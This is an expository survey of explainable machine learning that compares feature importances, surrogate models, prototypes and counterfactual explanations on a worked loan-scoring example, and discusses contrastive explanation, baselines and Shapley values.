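# Choosing the form of a model explanation: feature importances, surrogate models, prototypes and counterfactuals

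## What a model explanation is and the forms it can take

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. The description is a list of input variables, called features, such as a borrower's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in an email. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write this as h(x) = y, where h is the model, x the feature values and y the prediction, or output. In machine learning, an algorithm fits h to training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. The task is classification if y is one of a few labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", and regression if y is a number on a continuous scale, such as a house price.

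A model explanation is a statement that helps a person understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, require an explanation to be both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the model. An explanation can easily meet one requirement but not the other. The complete list of weights in a neural network is accurate but useless to almost everyone, while a short sentence about the same network can be easy to follow but wrong. Four forms of explanation are common: feature importances, which score the features; surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the original; prototypes, which are typical or similar cases; and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the output to change. Researchers call the field explainable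 AI, or XAI.

### A loan model with four applicants

A small invented loan model makes it possible to compare the forms on the same numbers. A lender gives each applicant a score:

score = income − debt − 10 × (number of late payments, counting at most two)

Income and debt are in thousands. The lender approves a score of 30 or more, refers a score of 10 to 29 to a human, and declines anything below 10.

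| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 3 | 40 − 15 − 20 = 5 | Declined |
| Ben | 40 | 5 | 2 | 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 | Referred |
| Cara | 38 | 14 | 2 | 38 − 14 − 20 = 4 | Declined |
| Dina | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 − 10 − 0 = 40 | Approved |

The example caps the effect of late payments to show what the forms of explanation can hide. Ana's third late payment does not affect her score, which would still be 5 with two. A correct explanation of her result can therefore still give the impression that one fewer late payment would have helped. Real credit scores can also stay the same when a feature changes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how FICO, the American credit-scoring company, sorts features such as debt ratio and number of late payments into bins, so a change within a bin does not move the score.

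### Why a person may want a reason as well as an output

Dina got her loan and probably won't ask for an explanation. Burkart and Huber observe that real applicants rarely want a detailed explanation of an approval, but would find the reasons for a rejection helpful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) names three uses of an explanation for someone in Ana's position. She could use it to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a different result next time.

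People who build models have a different worry, that a model can be right for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When they explained one of its predictions, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The shortcut also worked on the held-out posts because they had the same pattern. Christoph Molnar, in the introduction to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls such models "Clever Hans predictors", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's face and posture.

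*Goals of Interpretability*, a later chapter of the same book, retells a medical case in which a model of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma. Asthma is a risk factor, but the hospitals had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them died. Lipton points out that if the model had been used for triage, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The case also shows that an explanation in any of the four forms describes the model and doesn't establish whether the model is right about the world. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a true statement about the model but would have been dreadful medical advice.

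Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data doesn't reflect the consequences that matter in use. An explanation adds little when accuracy does reflect them. Burkart and Huber give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where algorithms have operated for years without explanations. The problem is well understood, and nobody has further questions about a system that avoids collisions reliably enough.

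### Local or global, readable or opaque

An explanation is local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. "Ana's score of 5 falls short of the 10 needed for a referral" is a local explanation, while the scoring formula is a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature that is important across the whole model may be unimportant near a particular case, and vice versa. For example, late payments matter a good deal in the lender's formula, but Ana has three, and one more or one fewer would change nothing for her.

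Another distinction is where the explanation comes from. *Methods Overview*, also from Molnar's book, distinguishes interpretability by design from post-hoc interpretability. In interpretability by design, the developer restricts the learning algorithm to models that people can read, such as a linear regression or a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the features). Post-hoc methods start from a model that already exists. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they only feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs, so they work on any model.

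The loan model suits the purpose because anyone can read its formula and check an explanation against it. Larger models are harder to read. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *ReasonX* (2026) likewise describes decision trees as often too large to understand directly. *Methods Overview* would apply the phrase "entirely interpretable" only to very sparse regressions and very short trees, if to any model. A person can still read part of a larger model, such as a single coefficient or the path through a tree that led to a prediction.

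Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against post-hoc explanations, at least where a decision can do serious harm. The central argument is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equal to the model, so one could discard the original, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of them.

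This argument applies most strongly to surrogate models, because a surrogate stands in for the model over a whole range of inputs. A counterfactual claims only that one particular changed input gets a different output, which can be checked by running the model once. *Methods Overview* makes a similar distinction between counterfactuals, which faithfully reflect the model's raw predictions, and popular attribution methods, which are themselves a kind of model on top of the model.

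Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They compared ten types of model at picking out people who had had a heart attack from 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. Their readable model adds up one curve per feature plus some terms for pairs of features. After they removed two features that reveal the diagnosis, it scored 0.8430 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The best of the other nine scored 0.8440.

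That is one dataset, and the gap can be much wider. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) reproduces a screen from a model-comparison tool in which a large ensemble of trees has an accuracy of 0.923 and a single decision tree 0.707. The screen is meant to demonstrate the tool, so it is little evidence of how common such gaps are, but it is enough to rule out assuming that a readable model will be as accurate. A team has to try one on its own data to find out whether it loses accuracy.

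### The four forms and their questions

*Questioning the AI* (2020) argues that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the user's question. According to Liao and Varshney, this position draws on interviews with 20 designers, which produced more than 50 user questions about 16 applications. The questions fall into nine categories. Some categories, such as questions about training data or the system's accuracy, lie outside the four forms, but most of the others match them fairly well.

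Feature importances give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Ana's score is 35 points below Dina's, and the difference splits into 20 points for late payments, 10 for income and 5 for debt. These numbers are relative to Dina, the baseline, and a different baseline would give different numbers. They are local importances, meaning they explain one person's score, while global importances rank features by how much the model relies on them overall.

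A surrogate model gives a broader explanation, in the form of a simpler rule that the original model roughly follows. One candidate for the lender is "decline anyone with two or more late payments and approve everyone else". This rule matches the original model's outcomes for Ana, Cara and Dina but not for Ben, so its fidelity (its rate of agreement with the original) is three out of four on this table. The rule is easy to remember, but it leaves out income and debt.

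Prototypes and similar examples explain a model's output by showing similar cases, which some people prefer to a number or a rule. Cara is a near match for Ana, with almost the same income and debt, a long enough record of late payments and the same outcome. A global explanation of this kind might show one typical applicant for each of the three outcomes. Lipton notes that doctors similarly often cite case studies to support a treatment. The reader still has to work out which of the shared features affected the outcome.

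A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues and also about a loan, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused and learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. In defining counterfactuals, they hold every other variable constant and prefer the smallest change that would produce the different outcome. With a debt of 10 instead of 15, Ana's score would have been 10 and a human would have looked at the application. An income of 45 would have had the same effect, so there is seldom just one counterfactual. An approval would have required a larger change than a referral, so somebody has to choose the alternative outcome before looking for a counterfactual.

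In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) distinguish three of these forms geometrically. If every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, importances show which axes matter, counterfactuals show where the boundary between outcomes runs, and prototypes show where the actual applicants are. The location of actual applicants matters because a method that searches only for the smallest change can land on a point where no real person could be, such as the paper's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for prototypes and report no new experiment, but the geometry shows why an explanation in one form does not supply the information in the others.

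### Form, algorithm and display

The form of an explanation is the kind of statement it contains. The algorithm that computes the statement and the display that presents it are separate choices. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) built the study in *Invisible Users* around this separation, treating a form as an abstract structure that algorithms compute and visual representations display. For instance, feature attribution can be computed with LIME or with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, and displayed as a bar chart or, for images, a coloured overlay.

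Each of the three can go wrong without the others. Algorithms that produce the same form often disagree. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, note that methods routinely differ on which features drive a given prediction. Displays can also mislead. Jin and colleagues showed 32 laypeople cards with different forms of explanation, in tasks such as estimating a house price or checking a diabetes risk, and found that people may mistake a typical example for a similar one. Both appear on the card as a single case, and the picture doesn't show whether that case represents a whole class or only resembles the one being explained.

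If an experiment finds that bar charts of SHAP values did not help people, the cause may be the chart, SHAP, or giving people scores at all. An experiment that tests only one combination of display, method and form of explanation cannot show which.

### Where the forms overlap

LIME is the best-known method that belongs to two forms at once. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to generate altered copies of a case, run the model on them, and fit a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting more. The linear model is a local surrogate, but users normally see its list of weights, which Liao and Varshney describe as feature importances.

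The double identity causes a practical problem. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a coefficient in LIME's linear model is a slope, meaning the change in output per unit of change in the feature, while SHAP returns contributions. The two differ in the loan model because of the cap. Copies of Ana with two, three and four late payments all score 5, so a line through those three points has a slope of zero. With Dina as the baseline, late payments contribute minus 20. Both numbers are right, and a chart headed "importance of late payments" could show either one.

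Counterfactuals overlap with examples. Bodria and colleagues define them as examples that resemble the input but get a different prediction, and Jin and colleagues also classify them as examples. By this definition, Ben is a counterfactual for Ana because he is a real applicant with the same income and a better outcome. Ben has less debt and one fewer late payment than Ana, but only the debt made a difference. A statement of the smallest change would have left out the late payment. A real case describes a person who certainly exists, but that person may also differ from the applicant in ways that don't affect the prediction.

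Surveys classify explanations by different criteria. Burkart and Huber sort partly by how an explanation is produced, and give surrogate fitting its own category. Bodria and colleagues sort by what the user receives, so they list surrogates as rules or decision trees. Some recent methods deliberately combine forms. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) match a case with its nearest prototype, then use importance scores to highlight the most important features the two share. They also use feature importances to help select the prototypes, and judge the selection by the fidelity of a surrogate model, which held steady or rose on six benchmark datasets.

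## Stating the question: why this outcome rather than which other?

When Ana asks why the lender declined her, she may be asking why no human looked at her application, why Dina got a loan and she didn't, or why she got further last year. Each question needs a different answer, so whoever writes the explanation first has to find out what she is comparing her result with. Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation cites only what makes the difference between the two.

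### How the foil changes the answer

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) uses a famine in India as an example in *Making a Difference*. An Indian peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not keeping enough food in reserve. Both can be right. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. The missing reserves might explain that difference.

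Another philosopher, Alan Garfinkel, used the bank robber Willie Sutton as an example. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* lists further readings of the question, such as why Sutton robbed banks rather than painting them pink, or why he, rather than Sue, robbed them.

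*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys what philosophy and psychology can teach the designers of explanations. In one example, Miller asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil (the alternative that didn't happen) is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

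In 1990 Peter Lipton turned this pattern into a rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In the famine example, P is a famine this year and Q is a famine last year. The drought meets the condition because there was no drought last year. Lipton modeled the rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that share every possible cause but one.

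The rule requires less than a full explanation does. In his standard example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, that explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Sober notes that only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis explains the difference without making his paresis likely. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis no longer explains the difference.

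A full explanation can also be less useful than a contrastive one. Peter Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes that the engine also needs to run, and removing one of those would just stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves them out. Someone debugging a model similarly needs to find causes of the error that the model doesn't need in order to work.

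### A check in two parts

A practitioner can apply the Difference Condition by checking whether the factor cited in the explanation is also present in the foil case. If it is equally present there, the explanation doesn't answer why this outcome occurred rather than the other.

Passing this check is not enough, because any two cases differ in many ways that don't matter. The blog post *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* gives the example of a friend who bought a house when the writer did not. The friend has black shoes and the writer has red ones, but this doesn't explain the difference, since the friend would have bought the house even in red shoes. So one also has to check whether changing the factor would have changed the outcome. With a model, one can do this by changing the factor and running the model again.

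The loan model shows why both parts are necessary. Ana can compare herself with Dina or Ben. Suppose she also applied a year ago, with the same income and debt but only one late payment. Her score then was 40 − 15 − 10 = 15, and the lender referred her. The table breaks down how far her present score falls below each of these three scores.

| Ana compared with | Late payments | Income | Debt | Total shortfall |
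|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina (approved) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Ben (referred) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana a year ago (referred) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

All three rows describe the same decision by the same model, but late payments account for most of the gap with Dina, none of the gap with Ben and all of the gap with Ana's earlier self.

A careless explanation is most likely to go wrong in the comparison with Ben. Ana has three late payments and Ben has two, so late payments pass the first part of the check. They fail the second because the cap makes her third late payment irrelevant to her score. Debt passes both parts because if she owed 5, as Ben does, she would score 15 and a human would look at her application.

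No single difference between Ana and Dina is enough to guarantee Ana an approval. Ana would score 25 with Dina's record of late payments, 15 with Dina's income and 10 with Dina's debt, and all three scores get a referral. To be sure of an approval, she needs Dina's late-payment record together with either Dina's income (a score of 35) or Dina's debt (a score of 30). Dina's income and debt together would give her only 20. "Mostly late payments" is a fair summary of the points, but it leaves out that changing her late-payment record alone would not have got her the loan.

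Differences can also partly offset each other. Ben scores 25 points lower than Dina: late payments lower his score by 20 points relative to hers and income by 10, but owing less raises it by 5. Peter Lipton lists cases with several differences among the questions his account leaves open. The loan model avoids this difficulty only because its formula adds separate terms.

### Other outcome, other person, other time

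Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort these comparisons into three types. A question can contrast two properties of one object (why did the lender decline Ana rather than refer her?), two objects (why did it decline Ana but refer Ben?) or one object at two times (why did it decline Ana now but refer her last year?).

"Rather than" and "but" questions require different computations. A "rather than" question compares the outcome of one input x with an outcome that x did not get, so its answer pairs an actual value with a hypothetical one, such as a debt of 15 where 10 would have brought a referral. A "but" question compares the outcomes of two inputs, x and x′, both of which occurred, so its answer is a pair of actual values, such as Ana's debt of 15 and Ben's debt of 5.

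The Difference Condition fits "but" questions better, because they come with a second record to inspect. Peter Lipton concedes that it applies awkwardly to other questions. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, yet there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Sober makes the same point with a coin that landed heads because it was heavily biased towards heads. The same bias explains why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails, so there are no two histories to compare. For questions of this kind, the check depends entirely on its second part.

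The two kinds of question are still closely related. Peter Lipton argues that someone who asks about Smith and Jones usually wants to know about Smith alone. Ideally they would compare Smith with a Smith who didn't have paresis, and Jones is a stand-in for that second Smith. Choosing Jones also holds constant everything the two men have in common, including similarities that nobody has noticed. Ana likewise probably has little interest in Ben, but comparing herself with him holds her income constant, so she gets an answer about debt.

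### Contrastive is not the same as counterfactual

Miller distinguishes "contrastive" from "counterfactual", terms people often use interchangeably because both involve something that didn't happen. A counterfactual concerns a cause that did not occur, such as Ana's owing 10, while the foil in a contrast is an outcome that did not occur, such as a referral.

An explanation can therefore be contrastive without being counterfactual, or the reverse. "Ben owes 10 less than you" is contrastive but doesn't change anyone's input. "With a debt of 10 you would have got a referral" is counterfactual, but it addresses the wrong foil if Ana was asking why she wasn't approved. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change that leads to any different outcome can make this mistake.

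All four forms of explanation can be contrastive. Feature importances are contrastive when the baseline is the foil, as in the table above. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes a similar approach to text highlights, which mark the words that mattered to a classifier. In its design, the model predicts first, and a second component then selects words as evidence for that prediction over another class.

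Surrogate models can also supply contrasts. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" that users can use to generate contrastive explanations, provided they know where the approximation holds. For example, the rule that declines anyone with two or more late payments is usable for explaining why the lender declined Ana but approved Dina, but not why the lender declined Ana but referred Ben, because the rule declines both Ana and Ben.

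When an explanation uses examples, the choice of example determines whether it offers a contrast. Cara resembles Ana and got the same outcome, so showing Ana Cara's case offers no contrast, while showing her a typical referred applicant would. A counterfactual explanation only needs its target to be the alternative outcome Ana is asking about.

A contrastive explanation identifies the difference between two cases, while two full explanations side by side leave the reader to find it. Miller complains that most existing work addresses contrastive questions without finding this difference. Suppose the lender draws one importance chart for Ana and one for Ben, both with Dina as the baseline. Ana's bars are −20 for late payments, −10 for income and −5 for debt. Ben's are −20, −10 and +5. The charts differ only in the debt bars, which are the shortest. A reader might spot this with three features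 but could easily miss it with fifty.

### Finding the foil

The simplest way to find the foil is to ask, and a form can list the options: a referral, an approval, another applicant's result, or the person's own earlier result. Miller points out that people who name a foil also reveal which part of the model they don't understand.

People often ask only "why?", and the system can't always ask which alternative they have in mind. It then has to guess the foil, which is usually the outcome they expected, since people tend to ask about what surprises them. Miller suggests that unusual features of the case could help to identify the foil, as could eye gaze or gestures in some applications. Similarity is another clue, because a sensible contrastive question compares cases with largely similar histories. These are all proposals, and a system that guesses wrong will answer a different question from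 the one the person meant.

The remaining option is a default contrast. A specific one works better than the obvious "rather than not this outcome". Miller reports Peter Lipton's argument that answering the obvious one means giving all the causes, and the contrast was supposed to avoid that long explanation. The lender could instead compare every declined applicant with the referral threshold and say so in the letter: "You scored 5, and we refer applications that score 10 or more." An applicant who had another comparison in mind can then at least see that the letter doesn't address it.

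### A test with software agents

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, measured what a foil adds. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that selects actions from a tree of goals and plans, based on what it has recorded about the world. It is not a machine-learning classifier, but its reasons are explicit, so researchers can count them.

In one example, an agent getting coffee picks up its own staff card. The full explanation of that action contains six factors, including that the agent was getting coffee from the kitchen, that a colleague named Ann was not in her office and that the agent ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's contains only two factors, that its own card was available and that it ranked using that card higher. The method drops everything above the point in the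 tree where the two actions diverge. If the user doesn't specify a foil, the method combines the answers for every action the agent could have taken instead, which makes the explanation longer again.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once full explanations passed about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the size of the problem.

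The results with people were more mixed. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 participants, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Later, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions directly. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

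Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (3.5 vs. 3.0 for the robot, 3.67 vs. 3.17 for the drone). Ratings of explanation quality did not differ. Participants given contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041), and across six tests that difference could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

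These measures capture how people felt about systems that were behaving properly. More trust would be a bad result if the robot were making mistakes. Winikoff cites an earlier study of automated driving, by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, that had a more objective result. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding, but they helped participants work out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

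In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version, the foil was badly chosen. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation gave the reason it had not tossed the pancake instead. Using that foil left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which is probably what an observer would have wanted to know. Winikoff offers this as a plausible reason for the result and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

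### Are all explanations contrastive?

Some philosophers doubt that contrasts add anything. Dennis Temple argued that explaining "P rather than Q" is just explaining "P and not Q". David-Hillel Ruben proposed a stricter version, in which the explanation must also show how P prevented Q. If either is right, a good ordinary explanation would be enough and nobody would need to look for a foil.

Sober's reply to the simple version applies to the lender. Decline, referral and approval exclude one another, so "declined and not referred" and "declined and not approved" both mean the same as "declined". On Temple's view both would have the same explanation. But Ana's debt of 15 explains why the lender declined her rather than referring her, since a debt of 10 would have brought a referral. It can't explain why the lender declined her rather than approving her, because even with no debt she would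 score only 20.

Peter Lipton's paresis case is a problem for the stricter version. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, and the lender's decision on Ana had no effect on Ben. Ruben later allowed connections other than prevention between the two events, which makes his view harder to refute but brings it closer to the view it opposes.

Wesley Salmon raised a different objection, that some explanations have no contrast. Suppose an urn holds one green ball for every four red ones, and a blind draw produces a green ball. Salmon held that the urn's contents explain why the ball is green, but not why it is green rather than red. Sober accepts both claims but denies that this explanation lacks a contrast, because the contents explain why the ball is green rather than purple. On Sober's account, the cited cause must make the fact more probable than the foil, and the urn's contents make green more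 probable than purple but less probable than red.

Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every question has a hidden foil. According to Miller, they think people ask about plain facts out of curiosity and about contrasts when something surprises them. This seems right for models too. A new employee who asks how the lender scores applications wants the formula, not a comparison. Another view is that a contrastive explanation is the part of a full explanation that bears on one foil, in which case much of the dispute is over which of the two to call an explanation. A practitioner can leave that open, because someone who is contesting, repairing or trying to change a particular result nearly always has an alternative in mind.

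### An explanation as a statistic

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, make a similar demand on mathematical grounds. They reject the comparison with human explanations as superficial, so their argument doesn't depend on how people ask "why". A statistic such as the mean reduces a large dataset to a few numbers, and an explanation algorithm does the same to a function. It takes a model, a distribution of inputs and, for a local explanation, one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP values, LIME's weights and the nearest input with a different label all fit this definition, as do error rates and measures of fairness.

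An explanation therefore needs to be more than a statistic. It needs an interpretation, by which Bordt and colleagues mean a clear relationship to some question that people can ask in ordinary words. Explanations without one, they write, "miss the point". They compare the danger of misreading such explanations to that of p-values, which even trained scientists mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true. One misreading they list is that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant. LIME's zero slope for Ana's late payments could be misread this way, but with no late payments she would score 25 and get a referral.

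Counterfactual explanations pass this test because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Feature attributions are said to fail it because the methods disagree so widely about which features are important that they can't all be measuring the same thing. That disagreement shows that "Which features are important?" is too vague a question, but each method could still answer a more precise one. For example, "How many points of Ana's shortfall against Dina come from debt?" has a definite answer, which is 5.

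Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply the missing interpretation. The mean and the median answer different questions, and statisticians know the limits of each, so nobody would compare them on a set of typical distributions to find out which is better. Similarly, a benchmark can measure how an explanation method behaves, but someone still has to say what the method's output means.

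## Feature importances

Feature importance charts that look alike can show different quantities. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature across many cases. The gradient measures how the model's output for one case would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between one output and a reference output among the features.

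### Permutation importance

To find out how much a model relies on a feature overall, one can scramble the feature and see how much worse the predictions get. This takes a set of cases with known outcomes. One measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again:

permutation importance of feature j = error with j shuffled − original error

Permutation importance compares a model's error before and after shuffling a feature's values, which breaks the link between the feature and the outcome. The method began with random forests. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) describes shuffling many times and averaging the results. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) divides the error after shuffling by the error before it, instead of subtracting them, so a value of 1 means no reliance on the feature and a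 value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error.

Suppose a shuffle swaps Ana's late payments with Dina's. Ana's score rises from 5 to 25 and Dina's falls from 40 to 20, so the lender would refer them both. Swapping Ana's late payments with Ben's changes neither score. The importance of late payments averages over many such swaps, so it isn't specific to Ana. It also doesn't show whether late payments raise or lower a score.

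Shuffling a feature can mislead when it is correlated with others. If high earners tend to have large mortgages, shuffling income creates unlikely combinations, such as a low income with a large mortgage. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that when a model uses two nearly identical features, shuffling one can cause a large loss even though the other holds almost the same information. A high importance therefore doesn't mean that a model retrained without the feature would do worse.

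### The gradient

For a single case x, the simplest score is the slope of the model f at that point:

gradient for feature j = ∂f/∂xⱼ

The gradient for feature j is the change in output per unit change in j, with everything else fixed, for a change small enough that the slope stays the same. Ana's gradients are +1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for late payments. All three are correct, but the zero for late payments, like LIME's zero slope, doesn't show that two fewer late payments would add 10 points.

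Gradients also depend on units. Ana's income gradient is 1 per thousand units of currency but 0.001 per unit, so comparing the lengths of two features' bars can be meaningless. Gradients also depend on whether one differentiates the score or the decision. The lender's decision changes only at scores of 10 and 30, so its gradient is zero in every feature for all four applicants.

### Integrated Gradients

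*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method that adds up slopes along a route instead of taking one slope at the end of it. The route is a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along that path, and the first factor is the feature's change from baseline to input.

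With Dina as the baseline, late payments rise from 0 to 3. The slope is −10 until the count reaches 2, two thirds of the way along the route, and zero after that. The average slope is therefore −6⅔, and multiplying it by 3 gives a contribution of −20. Income falls by 10 at a slope of 1, which contributes −10, and debt rises by 5 at a slope of −1, which contributes −5. The total is −35, exactly the difference between Ana's score and Dina's. Every contribution is in points, which solves the problem with units.

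### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the features are the players. One starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much the output moves at each switch. The result can depend on the order, so one averages over all N! orders of the N features:

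φⱼ = (1/N!) × Σ over all orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

S is the set of features that come before j in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The lender's score is a sum of separate terms, so the order doesn't affect the result, and Ana's Shapley values against Dina are again −20, −10 and −5.

Order does matter if the lender adopts a second rule, which approves applicants only if their income is at least 45 and they have at most 1 late payment. If an approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, Dina gets 1 and Ana gets 0, so the difference to divide among the features is −1.

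| Order of switching from Dina to Ana | Income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −1 | 0 |
| Late payments first | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −½ | −½ |

Changing either feature first loses the approval, and changing the other then has no further effect. Fixing only one of the two would still leave Ana rejected, because with Dina's income she would still have three late payments, and with Dina's record she would still earn 40. A reader of the final row could easily think instead that fixing one would get her halfway to approval, or all the way.

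If the rule uses "or" instead of "and", the lender approves anyone who meets either condition. Ana still fails both. In either order, the first switch now changes nothing and the second loses the approval, so each feature's average is again −½. Ana's Shapley values are therefore the same under both rules, even though she would need to fix both features to get the loan under the "and" rule and only one under the "or" rule.

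The scores don't show how the features interact. Under the "and" rule, income alone accounts for −1, late payments alone for −1, and the combination for +1, because the approval can't be lost twice. Under the "or" rule, the three numbers are 0, 0 and −1. Shapley values add half of the combined term to each separate term, so both rules produce the same scores. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) addresses this by first breaking the change between two points into these separate and combined terms, or "pots". It then divides each pot according to the shape of the model between the points instead of equally. This makes the explanation longer, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every added feature.

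### The baseline is a foil

SHAP, the method that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, normally measures contributions from the model's average output instead of from one person like Dina. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read such values as answers to a contrastive question, "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is that average. The chart seldom states the question, and the answer changes with it:

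| Baseline for Ana | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Late payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 40 | −10 | −5 | −20 | −35 |
| Average over the four applicants | 16 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −11 |
| Zero for every feature | 0 | +40 | −15 | −20 | +5 |

Income counts against Ana in the first row and is her greatest strength in the last. Debt matters less than income when she is compared with Dina, and more when she is compared with the average. All the rows are correct, but they use different baselines. Zero is a common default baseline, though it may look odd for a loan because it describes someone who earns nothing and owes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for image models and a zero vector for text.

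An average can also be a strange foil because, as Kumar and colleagues note, there may be no case that gets the average output. Nobody in the table scores the average of 16, and if approvals count as 1 and everything else as 0, the average is 0.25, which no applicant can get. Written explanations can use the average as a foil too. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP scores into sentences that described each numerical value as above or below average. Ana would read that her income is below average, which is true (the mean is 42) but irrelevant if she wanted to know why Ben got further.

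Even with the right foil, a score measures the total effect of differing from the baseline. Ana's −20 for late payments is the effect of going from none to three, and it doesn't show that the cap makes the third irrelevant. The score's sign also doesn't show which way to change the feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. That output is already the highest possible, so raising x would lower it.

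### Filling in the missing features

When SHAP averages over a background dataset, the analyst must choose how to fill in the features outside S, the set already switched to the applicant's values. The conditional version averages over people who resemble the applicant in the features in S. The interventional version takes values for the other features from the background data, ignoring their correlations with the features in S. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

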